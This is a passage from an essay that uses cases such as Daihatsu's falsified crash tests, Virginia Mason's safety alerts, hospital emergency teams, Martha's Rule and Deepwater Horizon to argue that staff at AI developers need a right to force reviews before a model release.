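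The committee found almost no sign that managers had ordered or tolerated the cheating. Engineers had mostly stopped telling managers about problems. One interviewee said managers invited staff to discuss anything but answered "So?" and then asked why the failure had happened and whether the work would be on time. Several employees wrote in a survey that anyone who said a deadline was impossible had to produce extra explanations on top of their normal work. This penalty was milder than dismissal or demotion, but it fell on people who were already short of time.

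Daihatsu also had an internal reporting line, which received 1,968 reports between January 2011 and June 2023. Each month the company's top three executives saw all the new reports, yet the committee found none that pointed to the falsified tests. In 2022 Daihatsu investigated only about 40% of reports, and it gave about 60% of those investigations to the department where the problem had arisen. It did not tell anonymous reporters the result, even if they had left contact details. One survey respondent expected a report to lead to a cover-up or a search for the person who made it.

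The three executives did receive one warning. In August 2020 and January 2021, after errors had turned up in certification documents, two departments told them in meetings that development needed more time. The executives kept the existing process and added two weeks. Nobody suspected fraud then, but the committee thought a closer look might have revealed how weak the checks were.

### Why a model release is more like a crash test

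An assembly worker repeats a short job all day and knows what the result should look like. A colleague can often fix a fault in seconds, and a stop delays the line by minutes. Daihatsu's crash-test engineers worked at the end of a long project, on specialised tests that few colleagues understood, and a failure could postpone a car's launch. Staff who test an AI model before release are in much the same position, although unlike crash-test engineers they can usually repeat a test without destroying anything.

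Andon works partly because each call is a small event. Using a right once or twice a year to question a launch that hundreds of colleagues are waiting for will feel like a much bigger step. A developer can reduce this difference by letting staff trigger reviews throughout testing, when less is at stake. It can also leave a few spare days between the last planned test and the launch. Those days would serve the same purpose as the cars waiting between line segments, because a short review could finish without delaying the launch.

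Toyota's fixed-position stop is also worth copying. A developer could hold the launch but let preparations continue during the review. OpenAI has its own timed pause rule.

A right to force a review might not have been enough at Daihatsu. The people who knew most about the cheating were the ones doing it, and they would have had to expose themselves to use the right. A colleague who noticed might have used it, but only if the reviewers were independent of the test department, which Daihatsu's internal investigators often were not. Routine checks would have caught much of the cheating without anyone having to speak up. In May 2023 Daihatsu disclosed that it had never run a right-side collision test and had submitted left-side results as if they were from that test. Its staff had discovered this by comparing the certification document with the original test report.

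## Virginia Mason: any hospital employee can halt unsafe care

In 2002, staff at Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle kept quiet about problems, much as Daihatsu's engineers did. Most believed they would face punishment or lose their jobs if they reported their own mistakes, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from an admiring book about the hospital. The reports that staff did write could sit on a shelf for months.

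That year the hospital's executives visited Toyota and watched a worker stop the production line. Cathie Furman, a nurse and the senior vice president for quality, noticed that the colleagues who came running did not shout at the worker. Some people in Seattle feared that health care involves so many mistakes that a hospital that stopped for them would never start again. Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, went ahead anyway, and in autumn 2002 the hospital introduced Patient Safety Alerts, which any employee can raise.

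### From the report to the restart

Employees at Virginia Mason have a duty as well as a right to raise an alert. Furman and Robert Caplan, a doctor at the hospital, set out the procedure in a 2007 journal article, which *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) summarises. An employee who sees a danger immediately halts any activity that could cause further harm, then phones a 24-hour hotline or files a report online. One of five patient safety specialists checks whether patients are at risk and grades the alert.

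| Grade | Typical problem | Share of alerts | Target for resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | has caused or could cause serious harm | about 1% | 24 hours |
| Orange | less severe, often involving several departments | about 8% | 72 hours |
| Yellow | a slip or hidden fault with no immediate threat to life | about 91% | one week |

For a red alert, the specialist contacts a senior executive, or the administrator on call after hours. The executive goes to the scene, helps coordinate the investigation and decides whether anyone involved should stop working, temporarily or for good. Kaplan wanted executives rather than supervisors to respond so that staff would see the hospital was serious. He asked each member of his executive committee to promise to drop what they were doing when a call came.

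The times in the table are targets. Executives sometimes wanted to close an alert when Furman or a specialist thought the fault could recur. Since January 2007, the executive responsible for a red alert has had to present it to a committee of the hospital's board, and only the board can close it. Board members get monthly updates on open cases, so some cases evidently stay open much longer than 24 hours.

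Treatment does not have to wait for the board. A nurse can give a delayed drug once a missing test result arrives, while others investigate why nobody ordered the test. An AI developer could likewise end a hold on a release when a rerun test gives a clear result, then take as long as it needs to find out how the original test broke.

Hospital staff also halt care without telling anyone in charge of safety. In *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, an interview study from Romania, staff described stopping when a label did not match a chart, resolving the mismatch and never filing a report. A hospital therefore cannot tell from its alerts how often people halt care.

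### Why most alerts stop very little

At first, only a "significant" event qualified as an alert. Doctors objected that some harm was unavoidable, such as an infection after surgery on a dirty wound. If a clinician and an executive disagreed about whether an event qualified, Furman decided, and she went to Kaplan if she was unsure. This usefully prevented any executive from dismissing an alert alone, but Furman found that people spent so long deciding whether an event counted that they were slow to fix the problem.

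In February 2005 the hospital ended the distinction. Anything that affected a patient's safety or well-being now counted as grounds for an alert, and the grade determined only how urgently the hospital responded and who was involved. Furman's examples of yellow alerts include an out-of-date tuna sandwich and faulty lifts that delay treatment. Brenda Simon, who worked in human resources, reported a loose strip of tape on a staircase and found it fixed the next day.

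The total number of alerts had passed 15,000 by about 2010 and reached 50,000 in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. That is about 160 a month in the first eight years and roughly 700 a month after that. By the end of 2014 the average was 879, apparently per month, and the hospital was aiming for 1,000.

If the shares in the table still held, those 879 alerts included about nine red, 70 orange and 800 yellow. Staff were raising nearly 30 alerts a day, but an executive had to rush to the scene only about twice a week. Most of the work fell on the specialists. Five of them would have had about eight new alerts each per working day, though the hospital may have hired more by then.

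The specialist who grades a concern cannot reject it but can underrate it. If a serious hazard is wrongly graded yellow, staff have up to a week to handle it and no executive is involved. An AI developer that copied this system would be wise to let employees challenge the grade, particularly when a launch is less than a week away.

The evidence on who raises alerts is patchy. By early 2004, informal surveys suggested that all staff knew about the system and about a third had used it. In 2007, Kaplan asked more than 300 people at a safety award ceremony whether they had used it, and well over two-thirds raised their hands, but the ceremony probably attracted the keenest users.

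### The nurse who refused to start chemotherapy

Staff told Sarah Patterson, a hospital executive, that they kept quiet because colleagues would shun them, reporting took too long, or nothing had happened the last time they reported a problem. One early case did much to change their minds.

In the Virginia Mason Institute's account, a nurse noticed that a cancer patient had not received the heart scan and urine test required before chemotherapy. The doctor told her to start anyway. She phoned the chief of cancer services, who agreed with her and told the doctor so. The doctor then phoned the nurse and berated her. She called the chief again, and he raised an alert about the doctor's behaviour. The hospital put the doctor on leave and suspended his right to admit patients. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person.

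The Virginia Mason Institute article on the staff survey gives a different account, in which the incident happened in 2005 and the nurse raised both alerts herself. In the book's version, she relied on a senior doctor she could phone, and an employee without such an ally might have given up. In both versions, the hospital acted promptly against the doctor. Disruptive behaviour by staff counts as a red alert, so abusing a colleague for speaking up can itself bring an executive to the scene.

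Leaders also tried to make it easier to admit mistakes. In 2003 Daniel Hanson, a doctor who had chaired the hospital's quality committee, wrote a prescription for 25 milligrams of a heart drug. The pharmacist read it as 75, and the patient, who was already very ill, died soon afterwards. At Kaplan's request, Hanson showed the prescription to a meeting of fellow doctors, and about half of them read it as 75 too. Hanson had also used an abbreviation that the hospital's accreditor had warned against. The investigation concluded that the ward clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped when they saw the abbreviation.

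The hospital now thanks people who raise alerts and recognises one good catch a month. But in 2011 its leaders accepted that some employees still did not feel safe reporting, and they started a campaign about respectful behaviour.

### Mary McClinton

On 4 November 2004, when the system was two years old, Mary McClinton, aged 69, came to Virginia Mason for a procedure on a brain aneurysm. The preparation table held three identical steel bowls of clear liquid: a dye that shows up on scans, salt water and a skin antiseptic. The antiseptic had been brown until the hospital switched to a colourless one. A technician labelled a syringe as dye but filled it with antiseptic, and the radiologist injected it. McClinton woke in severe pain. The radiologist raised an alert at once, but McClinton died 19 days later.

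Some staff had seen the danger beforehand. Caplan said people had come into the room, looked at the bowls and wondered whether the arrangement was safe. *Hospitals taking safety cues from manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes a hospital memo: "Many were aware of the hazard in the system." They also knew of a simple way to remove it. They had both the right and the duty to raise an alert, but nobody did.

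Fear may explain part of this silence, but staff may also have said nothing because the bowls had presumably been on the table for many procedures without hurting anyone, so no particular moment called for a passer-by to act. The "significant" rule probably made them less likely to speak up, because an untidy table did not look like a significant event until someone died. Staff at an AI developer could similarly get used to an unreliable test, especially if several earlier models had passed it and caused no trouble.

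The hospital told all its staff what had happened, and the news soon reached the press. Kaplan scrapped a draft list of 13 goals for 2005 and replaced it with a single goal, safety. The rule that every concern counts followed in February, and the hospital tied executives' pay to safety improvements. Staff also put the antiseptic on swab sticks, from which nobody can fill a syringe, so preventing the same mistake no longer depended on anyone's vigilance.

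### How much the hospital's figures prove

Individual fixes like the swab stick are the most convincing evidence for the alerts, because it is easy to see how each one prevents a repeat of the error. In another case, a colour-blind nurse gave a patient a wristband that meant "do not resuscitate" instead of one for drug allergies, and the hospital added words to the coloured bands.

The evidence that the alerts made the whole hospital safer is much weaker. Most of the figures come from the hospital or its institute, which sells training in its methods. A rising number of alerts shows that staff use the system, but the number could also rise if care got worse. In the 2013 staff survey, 80% agreed that people speak up freely about risks to patients. Participation had grown from 16% in 2004 to 88%, so an earlier score would have come from a small and perhaps unusual group.

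Nobody compared Virginia Mason with similar hospitals that lacked alerts, as researchers have done in trials of hospital emergency teams. The hospital also introduced the alerts alongside many other reforms. It was reorganising its work to follow Toyota's model, and it moved prescriptions onto computers at about the time it was learning from Hanson's mistake.

Falling liability costs have the same problem. Virginia Mason Institute reports that the hospital's liability insurance costs fell 26% from 2007 to 2008 and another 12% in 2009, or about 35% in total. The institute also reports that liability claims fell 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. That period begins six months after McClinton's death, when claims may have been unusually high.

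The hospital had also begun to admit errors quickly, apologise and pay patients' extra costs. Furman said that only one in eight patients who suffered an adverse event sued, generally because they wanted an apology and an assurance that it would not happen again. Alerts help the hospital admit errors quickly because it learns of them sooner, so they probably account for some of the savings. But apologising well could reduce lawsuits even if the hospital injured as many patients as before.

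The alerts do not seem to have been expensive to run. Before they began, the hospital employed six claims managers and three nurse reviewers. By 2007 it had three claims managers and five patient safety specialists, one fewer person in total.

In May 2016 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, made a surprise visit to Virginia Mason and found that it fell short on 29 standards. *TJC denies accreditation for deficiencies* lists the labelling of medicines and other solutions among them, the same kind of weakness that led to McClinton's death. The hospital said most of the failures concerned details, and it regained full accreditation within months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia Mason regains full Joint Commission accreditation*. It also had to contact about 650 dialysis patients from the previous six years because of a lapse in hepatitis B screening. Staff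 can report only what strikes them as wrong, so even a hospital with tens of thousands of alerts needs inspectors who are not used to its routines.

### Copies in England and Canada

University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire, an English hospital group, began working with Virginia Mason's institute in 2015. The group had been in the lowest quarter of hospitals for reporting incidents. It simplified its reporting form and began sending its most senior clinicians to support staff after a report of serious harm. Virginia Mason Institute's *Delivering change and developing cultures of learning across the NHS* (2021) reports that reported incidents rose from 31 to 44 per thousand bed days, while the share that caused harm fell from 19.2% to 15.9%.

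The share of reported incidents that caused harm fell because staff reported many more harmless ones. Multiplying the figures gives about 6 harmful incidents per thousand bed days before and 7 after. This doesn't necessarily mean care got worse, since staff may also have become more willing to report harm. The drop in patient falls causing serious harm, from five a month to just over one, is a better sign of progress than the falling share, because a serious fall is hard to leave unreported.

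Coventry was one of five English hospital groups in a partnership that researchers at Warwick Business School evaluated independently. They studied Virginia Mason's wider management method, not only its alerts. All five groups sped up the processes they worked on, but the gains stayed local at the two with the lowest official ratings (Jones, *Building an organisational culture of continuous improvement*, 2022). One of these two had three chief executives during the programme. Staff turnover improved at all five groups, but no more than at similar hospitals (Virginia Mason Institute, *The power of partnership*, 2022).

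Saskatoon, in Canada, copied the alerts more closely. From March 2014 it replaced 13 reporting procedures with one phone line, which patients and families could also use, and sorted the calls into four grades. Reports roughly doubled to about 1,800 a month across three hospitals, according to CKOM. Petrina McGrath, the executive in charge, thought even this was only a tenth of the incidents that were happening, according to Global News' *New reporting method targets patient safety in Saskatoon*.

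Saskatoon reproduced the growth in reports, which may be easier than fixing the problems reported. The Provincial Auditor of Saskatchewan's *Using critical incident reporting to improve patient safety* found that in June 2023 the province had 340 outstanding corrective actions from critical incidents, and that its health authority had yet to implement 94% of them. Those figures cover serious incidents across the province and do not measure Saskatoon's phone line, but they show how far repairs can lag behind reports. Such delays matter because prompt repairs persuaded Virginia Mason's staff to keep reporting.

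### After the merger

In January 2021 Virginia Mason merged with CHI Franciscan, another health system in the region, and became part of CommonSpirit Health, a national chain. Charleen Tachibana, the merged system's head of quality, said that year in *Washington health system scores high in safety and quality* that the alerts were continuing and that the new organisation was extending Virginia Mason's methods to all 11 of its hospitals. Published counts of alerts are hard to find after 2014, so it is unclear how well they took hold elsewhere. By 2025, according to the American Hospital Association's *CommonSpirit Health Elevates Quality Through Standardization and Systemwide Collaboration* (2025), CommonSpirit was standardising safety work across 159 hospitals, which could spread the alerts or replace them.

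## Hospital emergency teams that any nurse, and now any family, can call

Virginia Mason's safety alerts mostly concern faulty processes, and staff can take up to a week to handle nearly all of them, but a patient whose breathing is failing needs help within minutes. Many hospitals therefore have a rapid response system, in which anyone on the ward who notices a listed warning sign can call a team from intensive care to the bedside. Australian hospitals began using these teams, which they call medical emergency teams, in the early 1990s. The evidence on them is unusually good because it includes a large randomised trial.

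### A team that comes without the doctor's permission

In a hospital without a rapid response system, a nurse who is worried about a patient phones a junior doctor, who may phone a senior one, who may ask intensive care for an opinion. Anyone in this chain can decide to wait. A rapid response system lets the nurse bypass the chain and call an emergency team directly.

*A prospective before-and-after trial of a medical emergency team* describes one Australian hospital's team. A call went out by pager and over the public announcement system, and an intensive care doctor and nurse came with drugs and resuscitation equipment. Every ward displayed the criteria for calling them.

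Most criteria for calling the team are measurements. In the randomised MERIT trial, they included a pulse below 40 or above 140, a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 a minute, and a systolic blood pressure below 90. A nurse who calls about a pulse of 145 does not have to defend a personal judgment.

Under the last criterion, staff could also call about any patient they were seriously worried about, even if every reading was normal. Experienced nurses can often describe why they are worried, so this criterion is less vague than it sounds. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients on general wards* (Douw et al., 2015) reviewed the research and found signs such as agitation, new pain, not recovering as expected, and the patient reporting feeling worse.

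An AI developer could use both kinds of grounds. It could list events that always entitle an employee to a review, such as a test tool crashing or a model changing after testing, and also let employees force a review over any other serious worry.

### The MERIT trial

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports a trial that randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team (12 hospitals) or carry on as before (11). The control hospitals kept their cardiac arrest teams, which normally come only once a patient's heart or breathing has stopped.

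The researchers collected data for two months, spent four months training staff in the hospitals getting a team, and then compared the two groups over six months. Their main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. They left out arrests and deaths among patients who already had a do-not-resuscitate order.

| Per 1,000 admissions | Control hospitals | Hospitals with a team |
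|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| Main outcome | 5.86 | 5.31 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 |
| Unplanned intensive care admissions | 4.68 | 4.19 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Calls nearly tripled, but patients did not clearly benefit. Every outcome was slightly better in the hospitals with a team, but if the teams made no difference, a gap in the main outcome at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about 64% of the time.

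A later paper, *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009), gives the figures for individual hospitals. The main outcome improved at eight of the 11 control hospitals but at only six of the 12 with a team. However, the two hospitals with the worst starting rates both had a team, and their rates fell from 19.8 to 12.4 events per 1,000 admissions and from 15.4 to 5.9.

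Chen and colleagues found that, among hospitals with a team, those with more events at the start had larger reductions, by 0.59 events for each extra starting event. Teams may help most where care is worst, but the baseline was only two months, and a hospital that happens to have two bad months will usually look better afterwards whatever it does. The control hospitals showed the same pattern for cardiac arrests.

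A simpler explanation for the disappointing result is that staff often did not call. In hospitals with a team, staff called it for only 30% of patients who met the criteria and later had an unplanned admission to intensive care. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* notes that staff also did not call before 30% of cardiac arrests in patients who had met the criteria. MERIT therefore measured the effect of giving staff the right to call, which may be much smaller than the effect of the calls themselves.

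### Why later studies look better

Later reviews that pooled many studies were more favourable. *Rapid Response Teams* (Chan et al., 2010) combined 18 studies and found that cardiac arrests among adults outside intensive care fell by about a third, but found no reliable fall in deaths. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj et al., 2015) combined 29 studies and found a similar fall in arrests and a 13% fall in hospital deaths among adults.

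Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team. At the hospital with the public announcements, cardiac arrests fell from 63 to 22 between two four-month periods. The drop is striking, but MERIT gives reason for caution. Cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell in MERIT's control hospitals, by about as much as in many before-and-after studies. If one of those hospitals had introduced a team, researchers studying it alone would have attributed the decline to the team.

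According to *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes of in-hospital patients?*, a summary in a Canadian medical journal, the MERIT trial's 23 hospitals may have been too few to detect a real difference. Staff also had little time to get used to calling the teams. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports on a hospital that prepared its staff for 12 months, three times as long as the MERIT hospitals did. The hospital had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients, 5.6 times MERIT's rate, and long-term mortality among those patients fell.

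Two more studies fit this explanation. Tobin and Santamaria (2012), in *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality*, found lower mortality across Melbourne hospitals once teams had been in place for two years, far longer than MERIT's six months. Chen, Bellomo and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between early emergency team calls and serious adverse events*, reanalysed the MERIT data and found fewer cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths where a larger share of calls came early. Neither comparison was randomised, and hospitals where staff call early may be better run in other ways.

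The studies suggest that teams probably prevent some cardiac arrests if staff call them often and early enough. The evidence that they save lives is weaker, but hospitals kept using them without waiting for stronger evidence. A conference of experts recommended the teams in June 2005, the month the MERIT trial was published, and by 2006 none of the MERIT hospitals that had introduced a team had given it up.

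### Why nurses who see the problem do not call

*What stops hospital clinical staff from following protocols?* (Shearer et al., 2012) found that most staff who did not call had noticed the warning signs. At a group of Australian hospitals, 42% of the patients who met the criteria did not get the response that the rules required. Staff knew that the patient met the criteria in 69% of these cases and were quite or very concerned in 76%. The researchers interviewed 91 members of staff and concluded that the obstacles were mainly social.

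Fear of criticism stops some nurses from calling the team, but it may not be the largest obstacle. Jones, Baldwin and colleagues (2006), in *Nurses' attitudes to a medical emergency team service in a teaching hospital*, surveyed 351 nurses at a hospital with an established team. Only 2% said they held back because they feared criticism of how they had cared for the patient, and only 10% because someone might think the patient was not ill enough. Nurses may understate such fears in a survey.

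Loyalty to the usual chain of command was far more common. In the same survey, 72% of nurses would phone the ward's doctor before the team, although the hospital's rules told them to call the team. If they could not reach the doctor, 81% would call the team. Phoning a trusted doctor first is understandable, but it brings back the delay that the system was meant to remove, and the nurse may not call the team at all if the doctor answers "let's see how she is in an hour".

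Staff at an AI developer would probably behave the same way. An engineer who finds a broken test two days before launch will naturally go to the head of testing, and may then feel that filing a form would be an insult. A developer could make this less awkward by telling staff to file before talking to their manager, so that filing becomes routine and does not imply distrust.

### Rehearsing a challenge to a senior colleague

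In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues ran one of the best-known field experiments on deference in hospitals. They had 22 nurses on duty take a phone call from a doctor they didn't know, who told them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label gave 10 milligrams as the maximum daily dose. All but one set out to give the drug before the researchers stopped them.

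*Hospital nurses' compliance with medication overdose orders* (Rank and Jacobson, 1977) found nearly the opposite. The nurses knew the drug and could talk to colleagues, and 16 of 18 did not go along with the overdose. The studies were a decade apart and differed in several ways, but knowing the drug and being able to ask someone else probably both helped. An AI developer could give staff a colleague outside their own team to consult before they file.

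More recent experiments use simulated operations, in which an actor playing a senior doctor makes a dangerous decision. Trainers have borrowed several scripts, partly from aviation, to help junior staff respond:

- CUS stands for "I am concerned", "I am uncomfortable" and "this is a safety issue", in rising order of force.
- PACE stands for probe, alert, challenge and emergency, and takes the speaker from a question to taking action.
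- The two-challenge rule tells staff to raise a concern at least twice if the first attempt gets no proper answer, then go to someone else.
- SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) structures a phone call about a patient.

In *Teaching residents the two-challenge rule* (2009), Pian-Smith and colleagues put 40 trainee anaesthetists through a simulation, taught them the rule, and then ran a second simulation. The trainees challenged senior anaesthetists and surgeons more effectively the second time. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice alone may account for some of the improvement.

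*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised experiment with less encouraging results. Some practising anaesthetists attended a workshop on speaking up and then took part in a simulation. They spoke up no more than those who had not yet attended the workshop. Participants said afterwards that they had been unsure there was a problem, or had respected the other person's experience. A script removes neither obstacle, because it helps only once a person has decided to object.

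Some evidence for SBAR comes from a study of 16 wards in a Belgian hospital, *SBAR improves nurse-physician communication and reduces unexpected death* (De Meester and colleagues, 2013). After nurses learned the method, unexpected deaths fell from 0.99 to 0.34 per 1,000 admissions, while unplanned admissions to intensive care rose, as one would expect if nurses were getting help sooner. But the study had no control wards, and outcomes can change considerably without any intervention, as they did in MERIT's control hospitals.

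A right to call a team has an advantage over all these scripts, because the nurse does not have to win an argument with the doctor. One phone call brings in someone with more authority to have that discussion.

### Martha's Rule in England

Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021. Her family had told staff that she was getting worse. According to NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026), a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for a right to a second opinion, and the National Health Service (NHS) began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024.

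Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff must ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse, and act on the answer. Any member of staff can ask a different team for a review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Patients, families and carers have the same right. They dial a number displayed around the hospital to request an urgent review from the critical care outreach team, specialists who see very ill patients on ordinary wards (BBC News, *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*).

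The standard NHS contract for 2026/27 now requires hospitals to take part in Martha’s Rule, according to *The implementation of Martha’s Rule* (2026), a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson. The government extended the rule to all maternity services in June 2026.

People made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026). July had the most of any month, 1,678. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) breaks down the first 13,481 calls, up to March 2026, in detail.

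| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 32% |

Staff were right about deterioration in their calls twice as often as families, presumably because of their training, but they made only one call in seven. In March 2026, the 216 hospital sites that sent in usable figures had 156 staff calls in total, less than one each. Staff can usually reach the outreach team in other ways, so the low number doesn't necessarily mean they were keeping quiet.

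### How many of the calls were false alarms?

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to what NHS England classes as a transfer of care, which includes referrals to specialists and moves to other hospitals. Only 200 of these were moves to intensive care or a high-dependency unit, the level just below intensive care. Another 1,930 calls led to other changes in treatment, such as new tests, oxygen or antibiotics, and the remaining 1,832 ended in advice only.

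Altogether, 2,504 calls (19%) changed the treatment of a deteriorating patient. If every other call was a false alarm, the false-alarm share is 81%.

The 81% figure is probably too high. Another 3,340 calls raised some other clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication. If all of these were worth making, the share drops to 57%. NHS England does not publish how many of them led to a change, so the true share is probably between 57% and 81%. A further 3,360 calls were about poor communication, including confusion over when a patient would go home. Families might reasonably want help with this, but emergency teams are not meant to provide it.

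Even if 81% of calls were false alarms, that would not make the rule a failure. About one patient was moved to intensive or high-dependency care for every 67 calls. If each review takes an hour, which is only a guess, that is about two weeks of one clinician's working time per patient moved. Some of these patients would have been moved anyway, and not all would have died without the move, but the time still seems a small burden compared with a death like Martha's.

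The 1,832 calls that ended in advice were not mistakes either. Reviewers agreed that these patients were deteriorating but found that they were already getting suitable treatment, and a worried relative has no way of knowing that. A hospital that wanted fewer such calls would have to ask people to wait until they were surer, and by then the patient might be much sicker.

The figures are also evidence on whether worried people can notice problems that fixed criteria miss. English hospitals turn readings such as heart rate and temperature into an early warning score, and a high enough score requires a review. From June 2025 to March 2026, staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration. In 1,816 of these cases (81%), the score was too low to require a review. Yet 1,248 of those patients, more than two-thirds, then had a transfer or another change in treatment.

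When a high score prompts a review, nobody needs to phone, so these figures do not mean that the scores miss four out of five deteriorating patients. But worry evidently adds something to the scores. In the other 439 cases, the score was already high enough to warrant a review, and somebody still felt the need to call. Treatment changed in 360 of them (82%), so the rule may also help when staff have a clear warning but are slow to act on it.

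The daily question to patients seems to work well too. When it prompted a call about deterioration, treatment changed in 80% of cases, compared with 71% when staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. NHS England advises caution with such comparisons, but asking everyone takes little effort. Shortly before launch, an AI developer could likewise ask each person who worked on a model's tests whether anything had made them less confident in the results.

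### More callers and a lower hit rate

The share of calls about deterioration has fallen as the rule has become better known. It was 34% for the 10,119 calls up to December 2025 and roughly 26% for the first three months of 2026. The second figure is only an estimate, because it comes from subtracting the December totals from the March totals, and NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing reports. However, the two reports differ by only three calls for the months they both cover.

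Callers still correctly identified more deteriorating patients, up from about 216 a month to about 293, partly because more hospitals had joined. The benefit can therefore grow even as the hit rate falls. The risk is that the extra calls will cause review fatigue, much as nurses can stop responding promptly to bedside monitors that sound all day.

In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous outreach nurse describes early signs of strain. The nurse's hospital had run a similar service for six years, and for much of that time it received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with a real worry about a patient. It now gets more calls about complaints and waiting times. The nurse recommends explaining clearly what the service is for, giving people somewhere else to take other concerns, and supporting the staff who handle difficult calls, rather than restricting who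 may call. An AI developer would likewise need another route for employees who dislike a product decision but have no safety concern. Otherwise they will call for a safety review because it is the only route that guarantees an answer.

Emergency departments are due to adopt the rule next, by March 2028. A pilot at seven NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, needed no extra clinical staff. But it had only 69 calls in about seven months, or fewer than two per trust per month, so it shows little about how the teams would cope if many people in a crowded waiting room called.

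## Deepwater Horizon: everyone could stop the job and nobody did

The hospital trials showed that a right to call for help does nothing when nobody uses it, and the same is true of a right to stop work. On 20 April 2010, anyone on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, could halt a job they thought unsafe. The crew spent 80 minutes discussing a test result that should have worried them, then carried on. Oil and gas burst out of the well that night. Eleven people died, and the spill was the largest offshore one in American history.

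### What the companies promised

Stop-work authority applies no matter who is doing the unsafe work. "If you see it, you own it," one corporate safety manager told Safety+Health, a trade magazine. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, lists tripped alarms, near misses, changes in the weather and breaches of company policy among the grounds for stopping work.

BP was in charge of the well and leased the rig from Transocean, whose employees did the drilling. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) quotes BP's code of conduct, which committed the company to "stopping work if we ever have concerns" about health, safety, security or the environment. BP also promised not to tolerate retaliation against anyone who stopped work in good faith. Experts and witnesses widely agreed that Transocean's crew had the authority to stop work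 too. On paper, each worker had more power than an assembly worker at Toyota, where the line keeps moving if a team leader fixes the fault in time.

### Three failed tests and one that seemed to pass

BP had finished drilling and wanted to close the well temporarily, so that the rig could leave and another could prepare the well for production. So far, heavy drilling mud had held back the oil and gas. The crew was about to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater, and the cement at the bottom of the well would then have to hold them back on its own.

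Only a negative pressure test could show whether the cement was sound. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below the pressure outside it, closes the valves and watches the pressure. It stays at zero if the cement holds and climbs if oil and gas leak in.

The crew released the pressure four times. The readings below are in pounds per square inch (psi). The kill line is a separate pipe between the rig and the well.

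| Time | Pressure released through | Lowest drill pipe reading | Drill pipe reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | drill pipe | 260 | 1,262 |
| About 5:30 p.m. | drill pipe | 0 | 773 |
| Just before 6 p.m. | kill line | about 0 | 1,400 |
| About 7:15 p.m. | kill line | 1,400 | 1,400 |

The first pressure rise may have had a harmless cause, because fluid was leaking past a rubber seal around the drill pipe. The crew tightened the seal and topped up the fluid, but the pressure rose again. The third reading, 1,400 psi, was roughly what the oil reservoir would have produced if there had been no cement in the well.

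Jason Anderson, the Transocean supervisor coming on shift, offered an explanation to BP's two well site leaders, the company's representatives on the rig. He said heavy mud above the rubber seal was pressing down on it and passing pressure into the well below. He called this the "bladder effect" and said it happened all the time. The driller, Dewey Revette, said he had seen it too. Every industry expert the commission's investigators consulted said no such effect exists. Even if it did exist, releasing the pressure would have got rid of it.

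The crew then repeated the test on the kill line, where the pressure stayed at zero for 30 minutes. That result alone would have been a pass, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi, and the two readings should have matched because both pipes led into the same well. Something had probably blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that BP had pumped into the well ahead of the seawater. BP had made the fluid from leftover materials, which saved the company from shipping them ashore as hazardous waste.

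At 7:55 p.m. the crew accepted the test and went on replacing the mud. Oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:50 and reached the rig some 50 minutes later.

Anderson and Revette died in the explosion, and both well site leaders declined to speak to the commission's investigators. Much of what is known about the discussion therefore comes from BP's notes of its own interviews. Transocean disputes the three BP witnesses' accounts, but the accounts agree with one another.

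### Who had doubts

Don Vidrine, BP's well site leader on the night shift, seems to have had the most persistent doubts. He asked for the test on the kill line, partly because BP's permit specified it, and kept bringing up the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew found it funny. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the crew's reaction as teasing, which BP's promise about retaliation was unlikely to prevent. By industry custom, the well site leader made the final decision on the test, so Vidrine could have stopped the job without invoking any special right.

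Lee Lambert, a trainee well site leader, asked about the bladder effect and accepted Anderson's answer. He later agreed that it made no sense.

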